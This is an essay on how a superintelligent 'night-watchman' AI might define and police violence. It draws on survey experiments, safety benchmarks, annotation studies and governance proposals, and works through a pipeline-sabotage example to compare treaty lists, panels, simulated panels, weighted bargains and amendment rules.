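Westwood and colleagues changed the attacker's party or left it out, and found no consistent difference in how people judged the violence. Attentive respondents called a car attack justified 12% of the time when the story was political and 11% when it wasn't. This matters because a machine relying on public opinion would inherit people's bias if they excused violence by their own side.

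That is encouraging, but the participants judged whether the attack was justified, not whether it was violent. Hardly anyone doubts that driving into a crowd is violent. Loyalty could matter more in a scuffle at a demonstration when it is unclear who pushed first.

The instructions for labelling news reports in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) count a political demonstration as violent if it becomes violent at any point, even if it is the police who attack the crowd. A march whose members used no violence could therefore be labelled a "violent political demonstration", and an AI that learned from this label might restrain the marchers.

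### Broken windows and burnt buildings

People who build and test AI models have had to define what counts as violent. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) and *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) set out categories for testing whether models help with crimes. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) gives a definition for a similar purpose.

| Source | Threatening to hurt someone | Vandalism | Arson |
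|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Not stated | Not violent | Not violent if it only damages property |
| *Video-SafetyBench* | Not violent | Not violent | Not violent |
| *Don't Command, Cultivate* | Violent | Not violent | Not violent if it only damages property |
| Westwood and colleagues | Not tested | Not violent | Violent |

These sources agree about vandalism but not about threats or arson. The public seems to treat arson much like an attack on a person. In their fourth experiment, Westwood and colleagues asked people to suggest a sentence for a man convicted of a politically motivated crime. Nearly half chose community service for vandalism. Among attentive participants, only 3.8% chose it for arson, close to the 4.6% who chose it for assault with a deadly weapon. But respondents may have been thinking of people trapped in the fire, and they could favor a long sentence for a crime they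 thought was serious without considering it violent.

### Could an AI classify violence better than people do?

*WCLD* (2023), a dataset of Wisconsin criminal cases, used GPT-4 and the FBI's definition of violent crime to label each charge as violent or non-violent. The definition lists four offences (murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) but also describes violent crimes as those involving "force or threat of force". A kidnapping usually involves force but isn't on the list, so the definition could support either label.

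A more detailed rule helps people agree. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of anti-Muslim bias in language models, annotators used a written rule to decide whether a model's text was violent. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.84. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.84 means that they agree in 92% of cases. Kappa fell to 0.71 for the type of text where the framing was least explicit. But a text also counted as violent under the rule if it called a group extremist or dangerous, even if nobody in the text hurt anyone. The high agreement therefore shows that people could apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule matches the ordinary meaning of violence.

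*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models as judges of 56 requests about violence, extremism and other obvious harms. Every model rated fewer than 8% of the requests safe, but the share rated unsafe rather than "dual-use" ranged from about 58% to 94% across models. Translation also affected their ratings of the answers. Across six languages, consistency on whether an answer was safe ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Most of the models were small or older, so stronger ones might do better.

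The direction of a model's mistakes matters too. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested models on reports from Nigeria and Cameroon. A Llama model mislabelled 6% of battles between armed groups in Nigeria and 10% in Cameroon as violence against civilians. A peacekeeping AI that made this mistake could treat one side of a battle as murderers. AfroConfliLLAMA, a specialised model, made about as many errors in one direction as in the other.

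A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer such errors, but this would not fix a bad definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that a more accurate classifier reduces random error but can't remove the bias from an incomplete definition. For example, if the definition leaves out poisoning, a classifier that applies it perfectly will miss every poisoning.

### When the meaning of the word changes

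Even if the machine found out what most people mean by violence, that meaning might change. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls the gradual widening of words for harm "concept creep". *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) summarises his theory that a concept can spread *horizontally* to new kinds of harm or *vertically* to milder ones. Calling online humiliation "violence" would be horizontal creep, while applying the word to a light shove would be vertical.

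Studies of academic psychology found that "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" had broadened, but tests of whether words such as "anxiety" and "grief" had come to cover milder cases gave conflicting results. Haslam's theory of concept creep includes "violence", but it is not among these examples.

One proposed cause of concept creep is that serious harm has become rarer. If so, an AI that succeeded in preventing violence would itself cause concept creep. After fifty years without a war or a murder, people might use "violence" for shoving, and an AI that followed ordinary usage would start policing shoves. Another proposed cause is campaigners who deliberately stretch a word's meaning, and they would have much more reason to do this if that meaning determined what a superintelligence prevented.

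Broadening the meaning of a word can trivialise harm, but it can also help victims recognise serious harm and get something done about it. In 1800, many people would have thought a husband beating his wife was too ordinary to call violence. If the machine had to keep the meaning "violence" had when its makers switched it on, it would avoid concept creep but also miss moral improvements like the recognition that wife-beating is violence.

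### Six ways to decide about a pipeline

Suppose the treaty bans "violence" between states but doesn't mention property. A large country's divers set out to blow up the only gas pipeline supplying a small neighbour, and nobody will be near the explosion. Between them, Neyman and Forethought suggest six procedures that could settle whether the machine should stop the divers.

The first option is to settle the question in the treaty. Neyman recommends explicit bargains on whatever governments can foresee. For example, they might agree to protect pipelines and dams but not warehouses. The machine could then act immediately, and both countries would know the rule beforehand. But a commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suspected that today's governments could already make very strong commitments, and don't because they don't know what they want to commit to.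 A superintelligence wouldn't necessarily change that. The drafters also couldn't list forms of sabotage that nobody has invented yet.

For unforeseen cases, Neyman suggests a court-like panel of humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistants. The divers won't wait for a hearing, so the machine would have to stop them first and let the panel decide later whether they may try again. This seems reasonable, since a day's delay does the saboteurs little harm and an explosion can't be undone. Neyman doesn't say who would appoint the panel, which is the harder problem. The same commenter observed that powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when such judges were available. These countries couldn't defy the panel once the machine was running, so they would have even more reason to refuse to sign or to insist on choosing its members.

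The machine could also simulate a panel of people and predict what they would agree on, which would give it an answer before the divers reached the seabed. It could repeat the simulation with differently worded questions, and if the panel favoured stopping the divers in only 520 of 1,000 runs, that would show the panel had no settled view. But the country that lost couldn't cross-examine anyone or easily check that the simulation was faithful. Someone would still have to choose whom to simulate, and a panel of admirals might disagree with a panel of gas customers.

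Neyman's fourth suggestion is for the machine to work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength, though he says this needs to be specified better. In a simple version, suppose two large countries have 45% and 40% of the power and a small one has 15%. If the machine protects pipelines, the small country gains 10 points and each large country loses 3, because it gives up a useful weapon. The weighted gain is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and the weighted loss is 0.45 × 3 + 0.40 × 3 = 2.55, so the machine leaves the pipelines unprotected. With equal weights, the gain would be 10 and the loss 6, so the machine would protect them. The large countries' strength therefore lets them exclude their own method from "violence". The small country could pay them to change their minds, but the payment would look a lot like protection money.

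Amending the treaty later would not help much, so the first draft matters a great deal. Neyman thinks amendment should require a consensus of the major powers, which means any of them could veto a change. If the original rule leaves out pipelines, a major power with good divers can block adding them, and if the rule includes them, that country can't remove them without the others' agreement. Neyman doesn't want the amendment rule to name the United States and China, because they may matter little in a century, and compares such a rule to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power. But somebody would then have to decide which countries count as major powers, and the small neighbour would probably never be one of them.

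Forethought would let legitimate authorities update the code, for instance after a vote by everyone. Such a vote would give the small country's citizens a say, and most voters elsewhere would have no particular interest in the divers' success. The proposal leaves open who may vote and how. The survey results suggest that the wording would matter too. "Is destroying property violence?" and "Should the machine stop people from blowing up pipelines?" could easily produce different majorities. The second question is better because it asks about a specific act. Whoever wrote the ballot would still have a lot of power, and a majority could vote to leave an unpopular minority's property unprotected.

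The best combination for the pipeline is probably an explicit list, a rule that the machine blocks irreversible damage while a case is unclear, and a human panel on which weak states have real votes. The strong states would have to accept this before the machine exists, while they can still refuse.

### Too broad or too narrow

Forethought describes a dilemma between a code that is too broad and rigid and one that is too narrow or too easily rewritten. A code could also be broad but easy to change, which would let people correct mistakes but give whoever controls the amendments control over much of everyday life. Or it could be narrow but hard to change, which would limit the harm the machine can do but preserve every loophole. If a treaty left out property, for example, people could blow up pipelines for as long as it stayed unchanged.

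Neyman's argument about space suggests that a definition of violence shouldn't be made too hard to amend. He imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gave the other major powers parts of Canada and received the whole galaxy outside Earth in return. He thinks we should regard it as illegitimate today, because the major powers of 1700 couldn't speak for people not yet born and didn't understand what they were giving up. Governments that fix a definition of violence before they know what a superintelligence will make possible are in much the same position. But under Neyman's amendment rule, a single major power could hold later generations to that definition.

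Forethought would delay the final code until people have reflected carefully, even if that delays space settlement. But as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages from the centre, so later votes couldn't change the code their watchmen enforce. Forethought suggests that watchmen might switch themselves off once galaxies can no longer affect one another. This would free the settlers from an outdated code, but, as Forethought acknowledges, it would also leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering within a galaxy.

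### Should an AI define torture and slavery?

AI 2040's supplement on space would leave some of this reflection to machines, which would help work out the exact limits of its bans on torture and slavery. One such question is whether a terrible experience might be acceptable if someone needs it to have a very good life.

A commenter questioned this plan, arguing that if the AIs are good enough philosophers to define torture, they could probably solve most other important moral questions with slightly more time. The commenter asked why the treaty shouldn't wait until they had, and added that if the AIs aren't good enough, nobody should rely on their definition. One of the scenario's authors largely accepted the first point. He said that handing such questions to AIs is basically the right move, and that the scenario included specific rules to show what a solution might look like. He also shared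 the worry that the AIs might not be good enough.

The choice may be less stark than the commenter suggests. Courts decide torture cases without a complete theory of ethics, and an AI might do this well too. Governments might also accept its rulings on torture even if they would never accept its views on how everyone should live. But its rulings would be hard to check. Mathematicians can check an AI's proof of a theorem, but if an AI concludes that a lifelong labour contract isn't slavery because the worker signed it cheerfully, people can only compare that conclusion with their own moral judgement, which the AI was supposed to improve on.

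Another commenter objected that bans on slavery and torture are poorly defined and don't go nearly far enough. The reply was that people once fought wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other arrangements they have tried. The objector preferred *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. For violence, the AI would use the definition people would choose after long reflection.

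Relying on what people would conclude after very long reflection might avoid both leaving the definition to a careless majority and fixing it permanently at signing. But someone who has thought for a thousand years may have values that seem alien to us now, and many people would not want to obey them. One participant in the discussion suggested asking instead what our future selves would do if they were trying to help us by our present values. Then, if the AI told the small country that its citizens would eventually stop minding about pipelines, the citizens could reply that their present values are the ones that count.
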